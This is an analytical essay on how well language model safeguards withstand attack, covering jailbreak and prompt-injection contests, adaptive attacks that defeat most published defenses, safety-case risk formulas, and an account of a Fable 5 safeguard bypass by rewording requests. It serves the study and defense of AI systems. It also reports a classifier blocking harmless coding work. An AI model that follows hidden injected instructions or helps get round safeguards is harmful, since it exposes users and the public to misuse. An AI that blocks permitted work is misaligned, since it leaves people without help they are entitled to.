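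More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Participants broke every model, and they did so repeatedly across all the target behaviors. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. (A session can contain many attempts, so these rates are higher than the rate per attempt.)

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and reran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so a newcomer without access to these attacks would succeed less often.

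Nasr and colleagues tested defenses that researchers and companies had added to language models. Some add instructions to the prompt, and others retrain the model, filter its inputs or outputs, or check for manipulation using information hidden from the attacker. In the original reports, attack success rates against most of these defenses were close to zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defense with methods that learn from its responses, and against most of them they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

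One of these methods was an automated search, in which a language model proposes an attack, sees how the target responds, and revises it, for up to 800 queries. The following results come from 80 prompt injection tasks, with some of the defenses placed around two different models:

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
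| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a developer who tested only that attack could have reported a perfect record. The search succeeded on roughly half to four fifths of the tasks, depending on the defense. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

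Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents and together beat all 40 challenges. The participants did not know the models' names or whether a defense was in place, but they could watch the agent work and see whether an attack had succeeded.

### Bounded images and open-ended text

Perhaps the image classifiers held because attackers could change the pixels only within a set limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language model security is harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problem of securing image classifiers. Jailbreakers have no such pixel limit, and people may disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful.

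There are still a huge number of allowed images. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels, a black pixel that may rise by 0.3 can take 77 values, so an entirely black 784-pixel image has about 10¹⁴⁷⁹ permitted versions, whereas there are only 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Images are easier to search because small changes to a pixel usually change the network's output gradually, so an attack can calculate how to adjust each pixel. Changing one word in a prompt can have a large and unpredictable effect.

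This greatly affects how much computation a good search takes. The PGD attack that opened the white-box MNIST leaderboard used 100 steps from each of 50 starting points, or 5,000 gradient calculations per image. Nasr and colleagues note that a well-known gradient-based attack on language models takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of only 20 tokens. A reliable attack that takes little computation helps defenders, who can train against it and put more trust in the resulting score.

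The broken image defenses are evidence that limiting the attacker's changes is not enough to make a defense hold. Rando and colleagues concede that even robustness to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. The MNIST classifier's record also depends on the limit, because attackers who ignored it could usually fool the network by changing four pixels.

Disagreement about what counts as harm cannot explain the failures either. In many prompt injection tests, a program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action, such as sending an email, and attackers still broke the defenses.

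Some defenses for agents also hold up against open-ended text. In a "plan-then-execute" design, the agent chooses its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside material, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a new action. Nasr and colleagues did not test these designs because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios. The designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful, but they show that a defender can limit what an attack achieves even when the attacker can write anything.

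Rando and colleagues also argue that it is hard to define what a language model must never output, because an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They are responding to the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors because some outputs, such as bomb-making instructions, can be forbidden in every case, whereas an image classifier must output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat.

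The bird-or-bicycle contest would have been the best test of this explanation because it had a simple task and no distance limit, but Brown and colleagues never opened its main phase. If good defenses had failed there as quickly as language model safeguards do, the distance limit would look much more important.

### Training against a live attacker

Mądry and colleagues generated new attacks on their networks at every training step, whereas many language model defenses train on a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested three of these defenses. One of them, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on fixed prompt injections, but their adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The other two, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed in every case tested. Image models trained on fixed or weak attacks had failed in the same way years earlier.

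The MNIST network's robustness probably extended beyond PGD, the attack used in its training, since the gradient-free Square Attack did no better than the best PGD variants.

There is some evidence that the same approach helps with text. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) placed no limit on the inputs that people could use to make a language model fail. After the first adversarial training, people had more difficulty finding further failures. OpenAI's results with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, point the same way. GPT-6 Astra resisted it much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although other changes between the models may have contributed.

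Training against live attacks doesn't guarantee robustness, even for images. The photograph classifier had the same kind of training as the digit classifier and kept only 44% accuracy. Success seems to depend on how well the attacks used in training cover later attacks. PGD covers most of what is possible within a pixel bound, but an automated jailbreaker covers much less of what people can write. The attacks it misses may still work after training.

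### Scores and winning conditions

Part of the contrast comes from the different scoring rules. If one altered image had been enough to win, the digit classifier would have failed before its challenge opened, because its designers' own attack had already fooled it many times.

Conversely, a developer could score a language model the way the image classifiers were scored, counting a scenario as lost once any attack works in it. In Gray Swan's later contest on hidden instructions, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, no attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of 37 scenarios. That score of 65% falls between the photograph classifier's 44% and the digit classifier's 88%. The official result, that attackers broke all 13 models, makes Opus 4.5 sound much weaker than either classifier.

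The comparison favors Opus 4.5, because people made an average of only about 324 attempts on it per scenario. The Agent Red Teaming challenge had 1.8 million attempts over 22 models and 44 scenarios, an average of about 1,860 per model in each scenario. Attackers broke every model across all the target behaviors, so every model would score zero. The extra attempts are only one possible reason for the difference, because Opus 4.5 is newer and the later contest also required attackers to hide their success from the user.

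Scoring cannot explain most of the failures that Nasr and colleagues found. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting, the defense held on only 1% of tasks after the search, far below either image score. Scoring also cannot explain the failure of Constitutional Classifiers. The rules there favored the defense because attackers needed a single method that worked on every question, yet somebody found one.

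### A dozen submitters and thousands of contestants

The two MNIST leaderboards list outside entries from only about a dozen submitters, and Mądry and colleagues offered them recognition rather than money. Gray Swan's contest had nearly 2,000 participants and a large prize fund. Perhaps the image classifiers would have fallen too if as many people had attacked them for prize money.

For text, human attackers have an advantage over automated ones. Nasr and colleagues compared people with their automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) also found that human jailbreaks spread over several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses whose reported success rates for automated, single-message attacks were in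 the single digits.

Nasr and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because many people attacked each scenario separately while the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage therefore came from combining different people's successes.

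It also came from a few unusually good ideas. In the hidden-instruction contest, Gray Swan identified five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with minimal changes. Four of the five each came from a single person. Good attacks often worked on other models too. In one test set, the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A large crowd is useful partly because it is more likely to include someone who can find such an attack.

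HackMyClaw is the clearest example of why the number of participants is a poor measure of how hard a defense was tested. It drew about as many people as the Agent Red Teaming challenge and nobody won, but its entrants sent about three emails each, while Agent Red Teaming participants averaged about 900 attempts with immediate feedback. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, its organizer judges that a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once.

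Crowds matter less for images because, as Nasr and colleagues observe, simple algorithms that need little compute break image defenses far more effectively than people can. Four researchers were enough to break thirteen defenses in 2020. A larger crowd might have found the last few vulnerable digits sooner, but it probably would not have pushed accuracy far below 88%, because several kinds of automated attack had already stopped improving at about that score.

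### Low stakes and high stakes

Language model safeguards should attract more persistent attackers than research image models because the stakes are higher. A jailbreak that gives help with weapons or hacking is valuable to criminals, so governments and companies pay people to look for one first, while nobody profits from making a research network misread a digit.

But attackers have broken many defenses when almost nothing was at stake. Gray Swan's contests used simulated tools and accounts, so winners couldn't steal anything. The researchers who broke 30 image defenses had little to gain beyond a publication.

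High stakes also lead defenders to work harder. AISI found the same model much harder to jailbreak on biological misuse than on other harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect from this explanation.

The stakes mainly affect what people count as survival. A 12% failure rate may be tolerable in a model that reads digits, but not in a safeguard meant to stop a language model from helping with weapons.

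### What remains of the contrast

The contrast is partly a result of choosing two unusually good image defenses and scoring them leniently. The most likely reason for the rest is that the pixel bound and the training method reinforce each other. The bound allowed an attack that finds most errors with little computation, and training against that attack removed many of them. Crowds and prizes probably affect how soon someone finds a break more than whether one exists.

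Researchers could test this with a bounded challenge for language models. Rando and colleagues mention limiting jailbreaks to a fixed-length prefix or small edits of a sentence, but note that the field has largely avoided such artificial limits. A stable score under those rules for several years, from a model trained against a live attacker, would support the explanation. If the model fell as quickly as other safeguards, the bound would matter less than it now seems to.

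The table below compares the main image and language model challenges. The last column gives the strongest claim about the defense that each result supports.

| Challenge | Access | Attackers | Duration or effort | Success condition | Outcome | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black-box (2017) | Training code, no weights | 3 outside submitters listed | 3.5 months | Lower accuracy, pixel changes up to 0.3 | 92.76% accuracy left | These few attackers reported nothing better |
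| MNIST, white-box (2017–2022) | Weights | 9 outside submitters | 4.5 years | Same | 88.00% left | True accuracy within the bound is probably not far below 88% |
| CIFAR-10, black-box (2017) | Training code, no weights | No outside entries listed | About 5 months | Lower accuracy, pixel changes up to 8 out of 255 | 63.39% left | Almost none, as standard white-box attacks left 47% |
| CIFAR-10, white-box (from 2017) | Weights | Specialist researchers | Several years | Same | About 44% left | True accuracy within the bound is probably close to 44% |
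| Constitutional Classifiers bounty (2024) | Guarded chat | 183 active, by invitation | 2 months, over 3,000 hours | One jailbreak for ten questions | No accepted universal jailbreak | These attackers found none that Anthropic accepted |
| Constitutional Classifiers demo (2025) | Guarded chat with automatic grading | 339 who passed the first level | 7 days, about 3,700 hours | Pass eight levels, ideally with one jailbreak | 4 passed, 1 with a universal jailbreak | Breakable, but only after many hours of work |
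| Agent Red Teaming (2025) | Chat and planted text, with feedback | Nearly 2,000 | About 4 weeks, 1.8 million attempts | Make an agent break its rules | All 22 models broken | Some models resist more often than others |
| Nasr and colleagues' contest (2025) | Planted text, with feedback | Over 500 | 40 challenges | Make an agent complete the attacker's task | Every challenge beaten | None of the tested defenses is reliable |
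| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (2025) | Planted text, with feedback | 464 | 3 weeks, about 272,000 attempts | Harmful action that the user does not notice | All 13 models broken | Opus 4.5 was the hardest of the 13 to break |
| HackMyClaw (2026) | Email, few replies | About 2,000 | About 6,000 emails | Obtain one secret file | No leak | This agent resisted mostly one-off emails |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, final version | Guarded chat | Bounty participants | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | One jailbreak for eight questions | No universal jailbreak, 1 high-risk vulnerability | Probably stronger than the last-generation system |

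## Using survival as evidence when deciding on a release

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm the release is likely to cause, which a count of failed attacks does not measure. A safety case can connect that count to the likely harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British military standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case is that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm. If the model has that ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are good enough, and a failed search for ways to break them can be part of the evidence.

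### From hours of attack to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer that offers a model over the internet. The argument covers people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts first write harmful requests that represent the steps a novice would need help with. A paid red team then tries to get past the safeguards and obtain answers. The developer records how many answers each member has obtained after each hour, which gives a curve for each attacker instead of a single verdict. The developer does not ban accounts during this test, but adds the time an attacker would have lost to a ban. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks.

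The developer then estimates the expected damage per year:

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to work, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after working for time *t*. The developer calculates R once for a world without the model and once for a world with the guarded model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

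Safeguards affect *p*(*t*) by slowing people down:

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

*Q* is the number of requests a novice would make per week with an unguarded model, and *E*(*r*) is the time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards. A novice therefore makes the same progress as with an unguarded model, but with a delay of *E*(*r*). The red team measures *E*(*r*), while the other inputs come from expert judgment and tests of what the unguarded model can do.

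### A hypothetical example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that ten novices a year each work on an attack for 20 weeks of 40 hours, and each successful attack would cause $1 billion in damage. Each week of work adds 0.01 percentage points to a novice's chance of success without the model and 0.1 points with an unguarded model. The expected damage is $20 million a year without the model and $200 million with the unguarded model. The developer has decided to release the model only if it adds less than $50 million a year in expected damage.

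With an unguarded model, a novice would make ten harmful requests in a 40-hour week. The red team finds that each request takes 12 hours to get past the safeguards, which adds 120 hours, so a week's progress now takes 160 hours, or four weeks. In 20 weeks, a novice gets as far as someone with an unguarded model would in five. The expected damage is $50 million, of which the model adds $30 million, so the developer can release the model.

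| Change to the example | Damage the model adds per year |
|---|---|
| None | $30 million |
| Each request takes 6 hours instead of 12 | $60 million |
| Twice as many attempts | $60 million |
| Twice as much damage per success | $60 million |
| A novice can find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours | $170 million |
| Somebody publishes a universal jailbreak | $180 million |

The most important thing a red team can measure is whether attackers must spend time evading the safeguards for every request or only once. With a universal jailbreak, each novice would have to spend 600 hours finding it for the safeguards to limit damage as well as they do when every request takes 12 hours. The expert guesses can matter even more. If the experts are wrong and a success would cause $10 billion in damage, the model would add $300 million in damage a year even with its safeguards working as measured, and red-teaming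 would not reveal the mistake.

Suppose the red team also spent 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. If jailbreaks are found at a constant rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a novice as skilled as the red team would have a 55% chance of finding one in 800 hours. To bring that chance down to 10%, the developer would need about 23,000 hours of red-teaming with no jailbreak found. Most novices are less skilled than a red team, so these figures overestimate the chance that any one of them finds a jailbreak, but novices may not have to find one if somebody else posts it.

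Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is better than no model. They also warn that the approach is hard to justify when an attacker can do serious harm with only a few requests.

### What Anthropic reported before launching Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organizations. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had classifiers that detected risky requests and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

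In its launch post, Anthropic reported several tests besides the bounty of more than 1,000 hours. Outside red teams had not found a universal jailbreak for long agentic tasks, although UK AISI had made progress toward one in a brief testing period. Another partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with and without one of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and found that it complied with none of them. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that the testers included the US government and spent thousands of hours in total.

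Anthropic wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, so it aimed to make them require enough time and effort that they could be caught before anyone used them at scale. The bounty is only modest evidence that the defense does this. After 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks is still about one per 330 hours, and 500 people who each attacked the model for two hours on launch day would have matched the bounty's total hours. Sally Vincent of the security company Exabeam likewise cautions in Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* that claims of jailbreak resistance describe a single moment.

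### The order of June 12

Two days after the launch, Amazon called administration officials about a way around the safeguards that its researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls, which covered everyone abroad and all foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

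Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the Amazon method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and gives more detail in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes, which took several manual steps. Moussouris thought she was the only outside expert who had read the report, but a reporter told PBS that many cybersecurity experts had seen it.

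The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was and about what happened on the calls before the order:

| Question | The administration's account | The account of Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It gave access to abilities that threaten national security | It gave access to routine defensive work that weaker models can also do |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model | The government gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
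| Did it respond seriously? | It dismissed the problem and was overconfident | Its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |

The charge that Amodei refused comes from a public post by David Sacks, an adviser to the president, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. The reply about 15 minutes comes from an unnamed source in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Other accounts of the calls also rely mainly on unnamed people, so outsiders cannot settle the last two rows.

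The first row is easier to check. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test, and Moussouris agrees that other models would find the same bugs.

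Officials and Anthropic were arguing about different inputs to the formula. Officials saw that *E*(*r*) could be very small, because a simple rewording of a request had been enough to get past the safeguard. Anthropic argued that the model still added little harm, because an attacker could already get the same help elsewhere. Both could be right about the requests in the report, but Anthropic's comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. Officials could not know within a day whether a similar rewording would unlock abilities that weaker models lack. They also had reason to take the warning seriously because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic.

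The bounty's reported result could not have reassured them on this point, because it was about universal jailbreaks, and the Amazon bypass was too narrow to count as one.

### The idea of a model that nobody can jailbreak

Three days after the order, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described two ways the dispute might end. One was to make sure that nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though Axios noted that this may be impossible. The other was a change in the company's attitude, which might be enough, according to a source familiar with the administration's thinking. Axios presents perfect resistance as an option, not a formal demand. According to Sacks, the administration had made a much narrower request, to fix the reported flaw or withdraw the model.

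Moussouris argued that even the reported behavior could not meaningfully be fixed, because defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and write tests for it, and a model that refuses to do these things is worse for defense. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order, according to Techzine. Their letter is good evidence of how much defenders valued the models but weaker evidence about the bypass, since Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the report.

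The experts were right that no test could guarantee a model against every jailbreak, so requiring such a guarantee would have turned the order into a permanent ban. But officials could still reasonably want more assurance before release. They could ask to test the safeguards themselves, to see which attacks had partly worked, and to know how quickly the company would respond to a new attack.

The eventual terms were close to this. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. In the letter quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. None of them requires a model that nobody can jailbreak. Anthropic also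 promised to give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell them about significant jailbreaks.

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris objects to this extra blocking in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, and points out that attackers can still use foreign models and models with downloadable weights.

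### Finding and fixing breaks after release

In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the red team keeps testing the safeguards after release, perhaps through a permanent bounty. It also searches the internet for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers chose a month arbitrarily, but a simulation with example numbers suggested that it could be short enough for the developer to respond in time. In the simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit even when a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless, because novices needed time to make use of the model's help.

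In the hypothetical example, the developer can release a model that it expects someone to break, as long as breaks are rare and repairs are fast. The model normally adds damage at a rate of $30 million a year, which rises to $180 million while a published universal jailbreak works. If the developer fixes the jailbreak within four weeks, the total for the year is about $42 million, which is under the $50 million limit. Two such jailbreaks in a year would raise the total to $53 million, and one that lasted three months would raise it to $68 million, both over the limit.

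The repair needs testing too. Clymer and colleagues suggest making many variations of a discovered jailbreak and giving each to a different red-team member, to see how far attackers get before patches stop them. Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies to the specific technique in the Amazon report, so it doesn't measure how well the new classifier handles variations.

Monitoring helps only if the developer notices the break in time. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to look for attacks spread over many requests. That could work well against someone who needs months of help with a biological weapon. It is less reassuring for hacking, where an attacker might need only one exploit and a few hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving harms as an open problem, so their safety case fits the Fable 5 dispute less well than it fits biological misuse.

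Developers also have to decide which breaks to fix first. Anthropic and several partners have drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other factors. By this standard, the Amazon bypass would probably rate very low if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The scale would make such disputes easier to follow, but Anthropic proposed it just after a dispute in which it had a stake, so a government may want someone else to assign the scores.

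### When the developer releases the weights

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot rely on most of these measures. Anyone can run a copy without the filters or retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot see the conversations, ban the user, install a patch or take the copy back. A challenge held through a guarded chat service would not test any of this, because participants would not have the weights. Black-box attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier missed many of its errors for much the same reason.

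Suppose the hypothetical developer published the weights and, generously, that the safeguards still made novices spend 12 extra hours on each request. If somebody found a universal jailbreak soon after release, the model would add $180 million a year from then on. To keep the expected addition below $50 million, the chance of such a discovery would have to be below about 13%. If the developer initially thought that a jailbreak was 90% likely to exist, and that somebody would find any that did, the model would have to survive a challenge with a power of about 0.98. The developer could release the model as a monitored service even if it were certain that a jailbreak existed, provided it expected no more than one discovery a year and could fix each within four weeks.

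For released weights, it therefore makes more sense to argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge afterward. Clymer and colleagues note that how well the first method works is an open question and that researchers have already gotten around the second. A claim that the ability is missing also needs tests by people who have the weights and can retrain the model, since attackers will be able to do the same.

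One developer's decision to release weights can also reduce the value of another's safeguards. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out, an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. If a freely downloadable model offers the same dangerous help, the amount of harm changes little whether a monitored service's safeguards hold or break.
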